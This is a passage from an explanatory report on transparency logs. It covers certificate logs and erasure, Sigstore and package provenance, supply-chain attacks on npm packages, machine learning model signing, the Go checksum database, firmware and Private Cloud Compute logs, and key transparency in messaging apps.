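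A secret name is also poor protection for a server. Scheitle and colleagues guessed millions of names, and many attackers scan internet addresses without knowing any names. Kondracki and colleagues warn that an unguessable name can give administrators a false sense of security. On this view, the logs mostly expose servers that needed better protection anyway.

This argument is convincing for servers, which their owners can protect with a password or a firewall, but less so for people. Once a seller's name or a customer's email address is in a log, no password can protect it, and the remedy is up to the company that chose to put it in a host name. That company could usually have avoided the problem easily by using a wildcard certificate or putting a random number in the host name instead.

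Certificates are also an easy case, because the main thing they expose is the domain name, which an owner needs to see to recognise a false certificate. Valsorda considers the design of the entry the most important part of setting up a log, since it must let monitors find what concerns them without revealing too much. That is harder when the details that would show an entry is wrong are confidential.

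### Entries that nobody can delete

Suppose someone named in a logged certificate asks the log's operator to remove the certificate. The operator can't remove the entry's hash without contradicting checkpoints it has already signed. It could delete the certificate and keep the hash, and the proofs for other entries would still work. But monitors couldn't read that entry, so they couldn't tell whether the operator was protecting someone's privacy or hiding a false certificate.

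This conflicts with laws that let people have their personal data erased. The right to erasure in European data protection law can apply to names and email addresses like those that Roberts and Levin found. It has exceptions, including some for purposes in the public interest, so certificate logs aren't necessarily illegal. But even an operator willing to erase data couldn't recall the copies that monitors have already made. Closing a log once its certificates have expired doesn't remove the data either, because volunteers archive old logs.

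Somebody might also deliberately put unlawful or harmful material in a log, such as a threat or a private address, which engineers call poisoning. Everyone who copied the log would then store the material and perhaps pass it on. Certificate logs leave little room for this, because a CA has to sign the material, usually as part of a domain name, which is short and allows few kinds of characters. A log of free text, such as messages written by AI agents, would have no such limit.

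Valsorda dealt with both problems in his directory of encryption keys. A user could have submitted a fake key that spelled out a message. He thought the risk was small, since a key is too short to hold a useful image or malware, but he still put only a hash of each key in the log and kept the keys in an ordinary database. He also disguised email addresses in the log with a verifiable random function, a kind of hash that only the operator can calculate. If a user asks to be deleted, the operator stops revealing which entries belong to that address, although anyone who saved that information earlier can still recognise them.

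Material that might have to be deleted is then stored outside the log, where the operator can remove it. But monitors need the original keys to check the entries, and they depend on the operator for those keys. Valsorda warns that monitors can't tell whether the operator has lost a key or is refusing to show them a malicious one.

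## Logging software signatures and machine learning models

Browsers reject a public website's certificate if nobody has logged it, but most package managers, the programs that download and install software components, will install a component that nobody has signed. Signing used to be a burden for developers, who had to create a private key, keep it secret for years, and sign each release with it. Users needed the matching public key to check a signature, but an attacker who could replace a program on its download page could often replace the key published beside it. If the private key was stolen, the developer had to convince users that her new key was really hers.

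Sigstore, a project that runs a free signing service, gives these problems as its reason for moving away from long-lived keys. According to its security notes, certificates that last for years also require developers to re-sign every old release before the certificate expires, and revocation "doesn't scale well". Some programmers vouched for each other's keys in webs of trust, but Trail of Bits' *We sign code now* (2022) describes these webs as broken.

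*Sigstore* (Newman, Meyers and Torres-Arias, 2022) describes a system in which developers log in with an account they already have and sign software with a temporary key instead of a long-lived one. Public logs record who signed what.

### One signature, step by step

Suppose Ana is releasing version 2.0 of a calendar program. The first five steps below follow Sigstore's own summary.

1. Ana's signing tool sends her to a login page, for example Google's. When she logs in, Google gives the tool a token, a signed statement that its holder controls ana@example.com.
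2. The tool generates a new private key and public key.
3. It sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio issues a certificate for that key and Ana's address, valid only for minutes, and publishes it in a certificate transparency log.
4. The tool signs the program with the private key.
5. It sends the signature, the certificate and the program's hash to Rekor, a second public log. Rekor adds an entry and returns an inclusion proof.
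6. The tool discards the private key, which has never left the computer's memory.

Ana publishes the program with a small file containing the certificate, the signature and the proof. When a user downloads both, perhaps a year later, the user's software checks that the signature matches the program, that Fulcio issued the certificate, and that the proof leads to a checkpoint signed by Rekor. It also checks that the certificate was valid when Ana signed, so it doesn't matter that the certificate has since expired. Fulcio has little need to revoke certificates, because a key stolen the day after signing is already useless.

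The software must also check the name in the certificate, because anybody with an email account can get a valid certificate from Fulcio. A stranger's signature on a fake calendar program would pass every other check. The user therefore has to know which name to expect.

A thief who gets into Ana's Google account can sign as Ana. Sigstore's *Threat Model* states that the system doesn't handle compromised accounts, and advises all signers to monitor Fulcio's log for misuse of their identity. Like a domain owner, Ana may be the only person who can recognise the false entry. The log that lets her find misuse also keeps her email address permanently.

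*How to Use Sigstore without Sigstore* (Chang, 2023) argues that Fulcio and Rekor are inessential. Like Sigstore, OpenPubkey combines logins with temporary keys, but it needs less infrastructure. Docker Hub uses it to sign its official images, according to *Establishing Provenance Before Coding* (2024). A user may well be able to verify a signature without a log, but if a thief signs one file with Ana's account and sends it to one victim, Ana has no log in which to find the signature.

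### Rekor v2

The first version of Rekor has run since January 2021 on a database that answers each query, as older certificate logs do. Sigstore released a second version in October 2025 that stores the log as tiles, the static files that also made certificate logs cheaper. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* describes the other changes:

- The log adds entries in batches, so a signer waits a few seconds for a reply.
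- Each log runs for a limited period under its own address, and a new one then replaces it.
- A separate service supplies the time of signing.
- Signers should keep the inclusion proof with the file, because the log no longer looks up single entries on request.
- The search index is gone. Sigstore plans to replace it with a verifiable index, which can prove that its results are complete.

The new design also lets witnesses cosign the log's checkpoints. Sigstore switched this feature on in version 2.0.1 of the software, in November 2025.

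Most signers don't yet use any of this. In early 2026 Sigstore (2026) expected to make version 2 of its log the default within months, but it has since decided to keep the old one as the default "for the foreseeable future". Version 2 breaks some existing signing and verification software, and the move to quantum-resistant signatures will break some too, so Sigstore says it may be better to disrupt users only once. Version 2 runs in production, and projects can opt into it. One NVIDIA project uses it by default, partly because the smaller logs are more practical to monitor, according to NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing*.

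### Provenance, and how many packages have it

Many projects build and publish their software automatically. On GitHub, a script called a workflow can do this whenever a maintainer approves a release. GitHub can vouch for the workflow just as Google vouches for Ana, so Fulcio's certificate names the project's code repository, the workflow file and the branch of the code. The workflow then signs a statement of where and how it built the package, known as the package's provenance.

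PyPI, the main registry of Python packages, made provenance nearly automatic in November 2024. Package maintainers could already register a workflow as a "trusted publisher", which uploads releases without a stored password or token. *Attestations* (Trail of Bits, 2024) describes how the company's engineers built signing on the same login, so projects using the standard GitHub workflow didn't have to change anything. By the end of 2025, more than 50,000 projects used trusted publishing, which accounted for over 20% of that year's file uploads (PyPI, 2025). Sigstore also lists Homebrew, which distributes software for Macs, and Maven Central, the main Java registry, as adopters.

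Most packages still have no provenance. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2.0% and 6.6% of packages have it for their latest version, depending on whether the registry is npm (for JavaScript), PyPI, crates.io (for Rust) or RubyGems. The share is much higher among actively maintained packages. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) counts only packages with at least four releases between April 2024 and September 2026, and reports that on npm, 51.4% of the popular ones and 25.9% of a random sample had signed provenance. Registries contain many abandoned packages, which probably explains most of the difference.

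### Few people check

There is no good count of how many people verify signatures before installing a package. The best evidence comes from pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages. Since November 2025 it has had a setting, off by default, that blocks a release if its evidence of origin is weaker than that of an earlier release of the same package. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories with the setting turned on, 37.1% of which included exceptions to it.

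The rule needed exceptions because it often blocks genuine releases. In July 2023 a maintainer of semver, a package with about a billion downloads a week, manually published a security fix for an older version. Earlier releases had provenance and this one didn't, so pnpm refuses it as a "possible package takeover". With the setting on, 16 of npm's 1,000 most popular packages failed to install at their latest version, 14 of them because of that one fix.

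A release from a hijacked account can look the same as a legitimate one. On 31 March 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions of axios, a popular package for web requests, from its lead maintainer's account. One of them, 0.30.4, lacked provenance, but so did the maintainers' own 0.30.3, which had come from the same account. pnpm's rule could not distinguish the two and would block both.

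A rule that requires exactly the same signer is even noisier. It would raise an alert for 75.8% of packages with two or more signed releases, mainly because the certificate names the branch or version tag, which often changes. Ignoring the branch or tag reduces the figure to 13.9%, but users then can't tell whether a release was built from the main branch or another one.

Santos-Grueiro also reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious releases. The pnpm rule would have flagged 17 of them, but the attackers could have got 15 of those past it by adding their own provenance. Waiting a day before installing any new release would have avoided 36, because the registries had removed them by then. Waiting is also simpler, although it depends on somebody else finding the malicious code within that day.

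Developers don't seem to watch the logs much either. In interviews for *Why Johnny Signs with Next-Generation Tools* (Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues, 2025), Sigstore users barely mentioned monitoring Fulcio or Rekor. Interviews can't show what share of all signers monitor the logs, but these people already used Sigstore. A free monitoring program exists, and Sigstore reported in early 2026 that work had begun on a monitoring website.

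### Malicious packages with valid provenance

An entry in Rekor is evidence that a certain identity signed a certain file at a certain time. It isn't evidence that the file is safe, or that the people behind the identity wanted to sign it. On 11 May 2026 an attacker exploited this gap at TanStack, which publishes widely used JavaScript packages. SLSA (2026), a project that sets security standards for building software, describes three steps:

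1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code. A badly configured workflow ran the proposed code automatically, with access it should not have had.
2. That code put malicious files into a cache that TanStack's release workflow also used.
3. When the release workflow next ran, it loaded the malicious files. They searched the computer's memory for the workflow's login token, then used it to sign packages and publish them on npm.

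The attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages within six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The attacker did not need an npm token, and Linsley (2026) reports in *Postmortem* that none was stolen. The provenance correctly named TanStack's repository, workflow and main branch, so a user who checked for exactly those names would have accepted the packages. The malware then spread itself to more than 170 packages, including some from other companies.

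An outside researcher reported the attack about 20 minutes after the packages appeared. devtake quotes TanStack's admission: "We need monitoring on our own publishes." The maintainers could easily have judged an alert, since they knew they hadn't just released 84 versions. Another clue outside the signatures was that the packages had come from two release workflow runs that both ended in failure. SLSA notes that the usual verification tools don't check whether a run succeeded.

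The SLSA project says that npm's provenance reaches only SLSA Level 2, although some reports said that the packages met Level 3. Level 2 requires a hosted build service and a signed record. Level 3 also requires that one build can't tamper with another's cache or reach the signing credentials, and the project argues that this would have stopped the attack. It is defending its own standard, but the attack did depend on a shared cache and an exposed token. The project also concedes that a perfectly isolated build will still package malicious source code.

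Other attackers soon obtained valid provenance too. In June an attacker took over a Red Hat release pipeline and compromised 32 packages (Tech Times, *Red Hat npm Packages Compromised, 57 More Follow*, 2026). Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports ten malicious versions of one package in August, all with valid provenance. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) describes another case in September.

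Such attacks are still a small minority. In npm malware advisories from April 2023 to September 2026, Santos-Grueiro counted 4,229 malicious versions of established packages, and 119 that attackers had published through a project's own trusted publisher. Provenance also stops some simpler attacks. An attacker who uploads an impostor package can't produce provenance from the real project's repository, so a user who checks the repository's name will notice the mismatch.

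### Repeating the build

An outsider can test a package more directly by rebuilding it from the public source code and comparing the two files. If somebody tampered with the original build, a clean build should produce a different file.

Solarin and colleagues tried to rebuild 34,005 packages using only public information. Among npm packages without provenance, their program completed 50.9% of the rebuilds, and 52.9% of those matched the published package, ignoring differences that don't affect the running code. The program therefore reproduced about 27% of the npm packages without provenance, compared with about 53% of those with it.

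The provenance itself contributed little to this improvement. When the researchers rebuilt the same npm packages without using their provenance, the verified share fell by only 1.5 percentage points. The largest drop among the four registries was 3.6 points, on PyPI. Projects that publish provenance mostly had tidier build methods anyway. Provenance can also identify the wrong version of the source code, because it records the version that started the workflow, and some workflows edit the code before publishing it.

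A failed match is weak evidence of an attack, because most of the mismatches the researchers examined had ordinary causes, such as a newer version of a build tool. A successful match is much more informative, because it shows that the package came from source code that anyone can read.

### Signing a model

A machine learning model can consist of many files, some very large. Most of the data is weights, the numbers the model learns in training. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a tool for signing models of any format or size. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) credits engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer for the tool.

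The tool first hashes every file and lists the results in a manifest. For a small model, the manifest might contain these entries, with the hashes shortened:

```
config.json        5f1c08...
tokenizer.json     90be4d...
weights-1-of-2     c27a91...
weights-2-of-2     11d4e6...
```

It then signs the manifest instead of each file separately. An attacker therefore can't combine the weights from one release with the settings from another, even if the developer signed both releases. The signature and manifest go into a separate file, so the model doesn't change. If the developer uses Sigstore, the signing steps are the same as for Ana's calendar program, and Rekor records the signature. The second version of Rekor receives only a hash of the signed statement, which helps when a model has many files and therefore a long manifest.

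To verify the model, a user gives the tool the expected identity and login provider, according to the instructions for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1*. The tool hashes the downloaded files again and rejects the model if any hash differs from the manifest.

Developers can also use the format with ordinary keys and certificates, so a valid model signature doesn't necessarily mean that the model is in a public log.

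NVIDIA signs all the models it hosts in NGC, its catalogue of AI software. OpenSSF reports that Google's model-sharing site Kaggle has also integrated the format, and that staff from Red Hat, Intel, Meta, IBM and Microsoft, among other companies, contributed to the specification. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that developers on Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models, could sign the individual changes they made to a model's files, but not the finished model as a package.

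Sigstore has also introduced an add-on that checks models' signatures in Kubernetes, a system for running programs on many machines. An organisation that uses the add-on doesn't have to rely on each employee to check them. The number of organisations using it is unknown.

### What a model's signature leaves open

A manifest can also list datasets. A talk at SciPy (2025), a scientific computing conference, presented a version that covers a model, its datasets and related files together. Users can then check that they have the data the developer signed, but not that the developer used that data, or only that data, to train the model, because the hashes would be the same either way.

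Google (2025) says model signing is meant to show that an application uses exactly the model its developers created. Signing protects against somebody who replaces the weights on a download site, but not against a developer who trained the model to misbehave or an intruder who poisoned the training data before the developer signed the model.

These problems are harder to detect in a model than in ordinary software. Outsiders can read a program's source code and try to rebuild it, but nobody can tell from billions of weights how a model will behave in every situation. Repeating the training would require the original data and a great deal of computing power, and small differences between machines would normally still produce different weights, so the hashes wouldn't match.

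Users also often run a modified copy of a model, such as one compressed to fit on a laptop. Compression changes the weights, so the original signature no longer applies, and the user has to rely on whoever made the copy. People who use a model over the internet never receive its files, so they have nothing to hash.

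## Logging software updates and firmware

A signature can show who released a program, but not whether everybody received the same one. Phones and computers install many updates with little user involvement. A supplier could send one customer a version that copies her messages while everybody else gets the ordinary one. Both versions would carry the supplier's valid signature, and nobody else would have the altered one to examine.

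The supplier might do this unwillingly. davek's *Binaries Under Doormats* lists a malicious insider, a break-in in the supplier's production process, and a secret court order as the possible causes. A signature doesn't protect against any of them. The Hacker News (2026) reports that attackers put a backdoor into the Windows installers for DAEMON Tools. The installers came from the official website and had the developers' genuine signatures.

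### Taking away the secrecy

Suppose a phone installs only updates that appear in a public log, and a court secretly orders the phone's maker to send a journalist a special version. Her phone will reject that version unless the maker logs it, and then anyone can see an entry that matches no announced release and ask what it is. The maker could try to show the entry only to her phone, which is called a split view, but this fails if the phone requires cosignatures from enough honest witnesses.

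The maker can still carry out the attack, but doing so leaves permanent public evidence. That would be a stronger deterrent to an intruder or government that needs secrecy than to one that doesn't.

The maker could get around the log by sending everybody the same update, with hidden code that acts only on the journalist's phone. The log entry would look normal, so somebody would have to examine the update itself to find the code.

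### The Go checksum database

Programmers who use Go, a language developed at Google, share code in modules. The go command downloads these from wherever the author keeps them, or from a proxy server that passes on copies. Each project has a file called go.sum with the hashes of the modules it uses, so the command can detect later changes to a module's code. But when a programmer first added a module to a project, the command had no hash to compare it with. *Proposal* (Cox and Valsorda, 2019) suggested a single public go.sum for all Go users, kept in a transparency log. Google runs this log, which is called the Go checksum database.

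When a programmer adds, say, version 1.4.0 of a calendar module, the check works as follows:

1. The go command downloads the module and hashes it.
2. If the project's go.sum has no hash for that version, the command asks the database for one. If the version isn't in the log yet, the database fetches the module itself and logs its name, version and hash.
3. The command checks an inclusion proof for the entry, and a consistency proof that the log still contains everything it did at the last checkpoint the command saved.
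4. It compares the logged hash with the hash of its own download. If they match, it adds the hash to go.sum. If they differ, it stops.

The command also stops if the database doesn't answer. In 2011 Firefox accepted a certificate when it got no reply about the certificate's status, so an attacker only had to block the query. Cox and Valsorda's design prevents attackers from bypassing the check this way. Programmers who use private modules have to list them as exceptions, which also keeps the modules' names from reaching Google.

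The saved checkpoint makes a split view hard to maintain. If Google showed one programmer a false history and her computer later received a checkpoint from the real log, the go command would stop and print the evidence. The database also stores its tree as tiles that are the same for everyone, so requests for them reveal little about who is asking.

Module authors don't need keys or have to register their releases, because the first request for a version creates the log entry. Cox and Valsorda could leave authors out because they defined a correct download as "the same code everyone else downloads", which doesn't depend on who wrote it. Valsorda argues in *Inspecting the Source of Go Modules* that this is about as secure as having authors sign their modules, since authors can check that the logged hashes match the code they wrote. Services such as gopherwatch can alert them to new entries.

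The Go check is the clearest case of a relying party enforcing logging by default. It protects everyone who hasn't switched it off, whereas users have to find and enable pnpm's provenance rule for JavaScript packages. Google also had an easier task than it did with certificates, because it controlled both the database and the command. It didn't have to persuade hundreds of CAs to take part or risk blocking working websites.

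The check had a flaw, though, that put some users at risk. If the database's reply was valid but contained no entry for the module, the go command accepted the download anyway. A malicious proxy couldn't forge a signed entry, but it could pass on an empty reply or an entry for a different module. According to Go's report on the flaw, such a proxy could supply altered modules and an altered copy of the Go tools. The report lists all versions before 1.25.10 as affected, so the flaw may be as old as the check. Go fixed the flaw in May 2026, in two releases that Coopersmith (2026) reported to a security mailing list. People who used only a trustworthy proxy and database were not at risk.

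### What a Go entry leaves open

Anyone can check that the database never gives two hashes for the same version of a module. This check is useful because it requires no knowledge of the module or its author, but malicious code can also pass it. An attacker published a malicious module that imitated BoltDB, a database program, and then replaced the code on its GitHub page with a harmless version. Go programmers kept getting the malicious code that the database had recorded, while anyone who inspected the module on GitHub saw the harmless code. Valsorda recommends reading the downloaded copy instead and has built a website that shows it.

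Nobody checks whether an entry makes sense, either. According to the security blog reverse.put.as (2024), the database had more than 70,000 entries for a Homebrew repository that contained no Go code.

### Phones, servers and firmware

Other software logs differ mainly in whether the device or the user has to check them. If the device checks automatically, every user is protected. Otherwise, users have to know the log exists and be suspicious enough to check it.

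| System | What the log records | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Go | Name, version and hash of each module | The go command, by default |
| Pixel phones | Name of each system image and a hash of its start-up data | The owner, if she chooses |
| Google's Android apps | Name, version and hash of each app | Users and researchers, if they choose |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Hashes of the server software | The user's device, before it sends data |
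| Sigsum | Signed hashes | Usually the user, with a separate program |
| ArmoredWitness | Its own firmware releases | The device, as it starts up |

**Android.** Google has logged system images for its Pixel phones since 2021, starting with the Pixel 6. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency* explains that publishing to the log is a separate process from signing, so a thief who steals the signing key still can't add an entry. The thief could still use an unlogged image to attack an owner who never checks the log.

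In May 2026 Google extended logging to its own Android apps and to parts of the operating system that it updates separately. Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust* promises that any "one-off" version will be detectable, and Google provides tools for checking. davek, who took part in the announcement, says that full transparency "makes covert distribution infeasible". That claim is too strong for a system that relies on voluntary checks, since a journalist's phone could run an unlogged app for years if nobody tested it. davek also calls the log independently witnessed, but Google's technical page for the app log describes joining a public witness network as a plan.

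Google calls a log entry a "certificate of intent", meaning that the company intended to release the app. But in December 2025 Google accidentally logged a test package that it had never meant to release, according to its *Errata*. The entry has to stay in the log, so Google can only publish a correction alongside it.

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. People who use a model over the internet don't have its files to hash, but with this service their phone can check the server's software. Each server provides an attestation, a signed statement of the hashes of the software it is running, backed by its security hardware. Before sending any data, the phone compares these hashes with Apple's public log and encrypts the request so that only servers running logged software can read it.

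Apple also tries to prevent an attacker from sending a chosen person's requests to a compromised server. *Private Cloud Compute* describes how requests pass through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address, and the equipment that distributes them receives no information identifying the sender. An attacker would therefore have to compromise many servers to be likely to receive a particular person's requests.

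The phone still has to trust the hardware that produces the attestation. Trusting it became more complicated on 8 June 2026, when Apple announced that some requests would run on Google's servers with NVIDIA chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says a second append-only record lists all the Google hardware in the service. For components that could leak data, the attestation relies on hardware from at least two independent suppliers. Apple planned to phase in the full protections during a preview that summer.

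davek calls it "security theater" to log a cloud service's software but not the software on the user's device, because a compromised device could send the data somewhere else. davek is promoting a rival system, but the objection is sound, since Apple's protection depends on the phone performing the check honestly.

A Sigsum log is deliberately simple. A developer signs the hash of a release, submits it to the log, and publishes the resulting proof with the program. Users can check the proof offline. The encryption tool age and GNU inetutils, a set of network programs, both publish such proofs. Users originally had to copy the list of acceptable logs and witnesses from each project's instructions, and could end up using the wrong list. In February 2026, Rudberg announced that users could instead select a built-in list by name. The first production version of this list accepts two logs, run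 by Glasklar Teknik and Mullvad.

Firmware is the software built into a device. It often starts before the operating system and can interfere with everything that runs later. The ArmoredWitness, a small device that cosigns other logs' checkpoints, has its own firmware log and verifies its software at each stage of start-up. For the USB armory, a small open-hardware computer, Transparency.dev describes log entries that contain the source code version, the build tools and the hash of the finished firmware. Anyone can repeat the build and compare the hashes. The entries are also signed, so the owner of the signing key can check the log for releases she didn't make.

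### Judging what is behind a hash

If a log contains only hashes, outsiders can count the releases and notice an unexpected one, but they can't tell whether an expected release has a backdoor. Google says it audits the code of Pixel images before logging them, so an owner who finds her phone's image in the log still has to trust Google's audit.

A build is reproducible if the same source code always produces exactly the same file, so outsiders can check a published file by building it themselves and comparing the two. Many builds aren't reproducible because the build tools add details such as the time or the folder name to the file. According to The Go Blog, the Go team removed all such differences from the Go toolchain, the programs that turn Go code into working software, starting with version 1.21.0. Earlier versions could be reproduced, but it took so much effort that probably nobody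 did.

The toolchain needs this protection because the go command can download and run a newer version automatically. Google records each version's hash in the checksum database and checks the builds itself, but that wouldn't expose a backdoor that Google wanted to hide. Ayer, who doesn't work for Google, has run an auditor for the database since 2020. *I'm Independently Verifying Go's Reproducible Builds* (agwa.name, 2025) describes how the auditor also rebuilds every new toolchain from source. By October 2025 it had built 2,672 toolchains, and all of them matched the recorded hashes.

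The match doesn't rule out a backdoor in the source code, and Ayer also had to deal with some less obvious gaps:

- Building Go requires an older copy of Go, which could itself insert a backdoor. He started from a version old enough to build with a C compiler, and repeated the process with two compilers on two operating systems. The results were identical.
- The macOS versions contain signatures that only Google can make. His program removes them before comparing the files, using code written by Google. He didn't understand that code at first, but later learned enough to be confident in it.
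- Google could give his auditor, and nobody else, source code with a backdoor. He publishes the hash of the source code he receives so that others can compare it with theirs.

The last of these is a targeted release again, this time aimed at the person checking.

Apple gives researchers the finished software for Private Cloud Compute, along with source code for some important parts. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for checking the log and for running the server software in a simulated server on a Mac. Apple offers up to $1 million for reports of serious flaws. But it can take up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software, so phones may accept a version for weeks before outsiders can examine it.

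A researcher at the security firm Sentry used the simulated server to find a flaw in the program that prepares servers as they start. An attacker could use the flaw to write files with full administrative rights and redirect a server's operational data. According to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), Apple paid $150,000 for the discovery. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the official record of the flaw, lists all server software before release 5E290.3 as affected. The faulty program was part of Apple's published software, so comparing hashes with the log could not have revealed the flaw.

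No one is known to have caught a targeted malicious update through these logs. The logs may have deterred attackers, or attackers may have picked one of the many products that have no log. On Android, attacks may also have gone unnoticed because few people run the checks.

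## Logging the keys of encrypted messaging

Messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Signal encrypt each message on the sender's phone so that only the recipient's devices can read it. To do this, the sender's phone needs the recipient's public key, which it gets from the company that runs the service. If the server sends Bob's phone an eavesdropper's key instead of Alice's, the eavesdropper can read Bob's message, encrypt it again with Alice's real key and pass it on without either of them noticing. An intruder in the company's servers could switch the keys, or the company could do so under a court order.

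Alice and Bob can already check that their phones have the right keys by scanning a code on each other's screens or comparing a long number. But few Signal users do so regularly, according to *Defending Against Attack on the Cloned* (Teng and Rasmussen, 2024). Apple's *Advancing iMessage security* notes that every new device creates new keys, so people would have to keep repeating the check in each conversation.

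### Why a public list won't do

If the company had to put every key in a public log, Alice could look for false ones under her name. *CONIKS* (Melara, Blankstein and colleagues, 2015) describes two problems with modelling such a log on the certificate logs. It would publish every user's name. It would also need monitors, and although a website's owner might pay for one, it isn't clear who would monitor the log for ordinary people, or for the many services too small to attract outside attention.

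Bob also needs Alice's current key, whereas a browser will accept any valid certificate for a website. If Alice replaces her key because somebody stole her phone, the old key stays in the log, and the server could give it to Bob with a valid inclusion proof. Alice needs to check past entries as well as the latest one, because an attacker could add a false key, wait for Bob to fetch it, and then restore the real one.

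### One place for each user

CONIKS replaces the list with a directory, a Merkle tree in which each name has exactly one place. A verifiable random function (VRF) determines the place. (The original CONIKS used a simpler relative of the VRF.) The company uses a private key to turn Alice's name into a random-looking value, with a proof that the value is correct. Anyone with the name, the value and the proof can check them using the matching public key, but can't work out the value for any other name. An ordinary hash would give much less privacy, since a stranger could hash every possible phone number and look for matches.

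The function must also allow only one value per name. Otherwise the company could give Alice two places in the same tree, then show her the real key in one and show Bob a false key in the other.

The value is a string of bits that gives the route down the tree, left for 0 and right for 1, until no other user shares the route. With four users and five-bit values, the tree might look like this:

```
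                   top
               /         \
             0             1
           /   \         /   \
         00     01     10     11
       Alice    Bob   Carol   Dan
       00101   01110  10011  11010
```

At each place the company stores a cryptographic commitment to the user's name and key, which hides them but can't later be opened to a different name or key. When Bob looks up Alice, he gets her key, the information that opens the commitment, and the hashes he needs to calculate the top hash.

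The company can also prove that somebody isn't in the directory. Suppose Bob looks up Erin, whose value would be 11101. The company sends him the entry at 11010, the hash of branch 10 and the hash of branch 0. If Bob can compute the signed top hash from these, the entry at 11010 must be the only one in branch 11, so Erin has no key in the directory. Bob learns that someone has the value 11010, but not that it belongs to Dan.

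Alice's phone does the monitoring by fetching her entry whenever the company updates the directory and checking that it contains the right key. It needs only the hashes along one route, which Melara and colleagues estimated at 17.6 kilobytes a day for a service with billions of users. The phone is unusually well placed to recognise a false entry because it created the real key. It prompts Alice only about unexpected changes, which may come from a new device of hers.

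The company could still show Alice and Bob different trees. In CONIKS, each signed top hash includes a hash of the previous one, so the company would have to keep showing them separate versions forever. Messaging services would audit each other by comparing top hashes, which would take 2.5 kilobytes of data a day for each service.

CONIKS would update the directory about once an hour, and a new user would rely on the company's signed promise until the next update. *SEEMless* (Chase, Deshpande and colleagues, 2019) reduced the delay to less than a minute. WhatsApp based its directory on SEEMless and added ideas from Parakeet, a later design for running such directories at very large scale.

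Newer designs also deal more directly with old keys. *Key Transparency Protocol* (McMillion and Linker, 2026) gives every version of Alice's key its own entry in the directory. To show that her third key is current, the company can prove that version 3 is in the directory and version 4 isn't. Each time the directory changes, its top hash goes into an ordinary append-only log, so the company can't quietly rewrite an earlier version.

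Signal combines a log and a directory in a similar way. *Introducing Automatic Key Verification* (Yen, 2026) describes a search that starts in the middle of the log, checks whether Alice was already in the directory at that point, and discards half of the remaining entries at each step. In a log with a billion entries, this takes at most 30 steps. Alice's phone follows the same route, so it checks the entries that Bob's phone would rely on.

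### A small directory in four steps

Valsorda built his directory for users of the encryption tool age, and it gets by with a plain log. It began as an ordinary web service, where people prove that they control an email address by opening a link and then set a key for it. He added transparency in four steps:

| Step | What a log entry contains | What the step prevents | Lines of code added |
|---|---|---|---|
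| Log every key | Email address and key | The operator gives somebody a false key and leaves no public trace | 259 |
| Hide the names | VRF value of the address, and the key | Strangers copy every user's address from the log | 125 |
| Hash the keys | VRF value and a hash of the key | Somebody disguises an offensive message as a key and makes it permanent | 93 |
| Add witnesses | No change | The operator shows users and monitors different logs | 43 |

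The finished program is only 463 lines longer than the original, because the later steps replaced some of the earlier code. People use the website as they did before.

Some of the protection depends on small decisions, such as having the server remove spaces from addresses and convert them to lowercase, because few people would think to search the log for every way of writing their own address. The server also saves each key before logging its hash, so every hash in the log has a key that monitors can check. Strangers can still test whether a particular address is in the directory, but only by asking the server, which limits how often they can ask.

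Two of the problems that CONIKS addressed remain. Alice has to download the whole log to monitor her address. The inclusion proof shows that a key is in the log but not that it is her latest, so the operator could keep handing out a key she has replaced. Valsorda expected verifiable indexes, which are still experimental, to solve both problems and to be ready for production by the end of 2026.

### WhatsApp, iMessage and Signal

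WhatsApp was the first messaging service to deploy a key directory of this kind, according to Apple. Cloudflare has audited it since September 2024. Meunier and Galicer, in *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages*, describe two checks. For each update, WhatsApp sends Cloudflare a running number, the old top hash and the new one. Cloudflare signs them after checking that the numbers are consecutive and that it hasn't already seen a different update with the same number. A slower program then replays all the changes to check that WhatsApp only added entries. Cloudflare's signature is therefore evidence against a split view, but evidence that the directory is correctly built comes only after the replay.

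Such an auditor does more work than a witness. Meunier notes in *A witness ecosystem* that it has to be designed for one kind of log and can be costly to run. Cloudflare sees only hashes, not phone numbers or keys. WhatsApp publishes the same data, so anyone can repeat the check. Meta's *Key transparency comes to Messenger* (2025) also announced key transparency for Messenger's encrypted chats.

**Apple** introduced Contact Key Verification for iMessage in 2023. Alice gets a warning about Bob's keys only if both of them have switched it on. Each of her devices regularly compares Apple's directory with a list of her devices that Apple can store but can't read. New keys work at once because Apple signs a promise to add them to its log. The phone itself checks that Apple does so within 48 hours, whereas Chrome leaves the equivalent check of SCTs to Google's servers.

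Apple also uses gossip, which browsers never managed to adopt. Phones put hashes of the log in the encrypted part of a small share of messages, and the recipients' phones check that these are consistent with the hashes they have already seen. This is much easier for a messaging app than for a browser, because the app's users are already in contact. An eavesdropper who had replaced the keys in one conversation could alter the hashes there, but hashes sent in the victim's other conversations could still reveal the attack.

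Apple acknowledged that some faults can be detected only by an outside auditor, but it launched the system with an internal auditor. It gave the log's scale as the reason. The log received more than two billion entries a week, about as many as one of the largest certificate logs had collected in four years. Apple said it would share its plans for public auditing in 2024.

**Signal** launched its version, Automatic Key Verification, on 11 August 2026. The app automatically checks its user's own entry, but Bob has to open Alice's profile and press a button to check hers. He also needs her phone number, which many Signal users hide.

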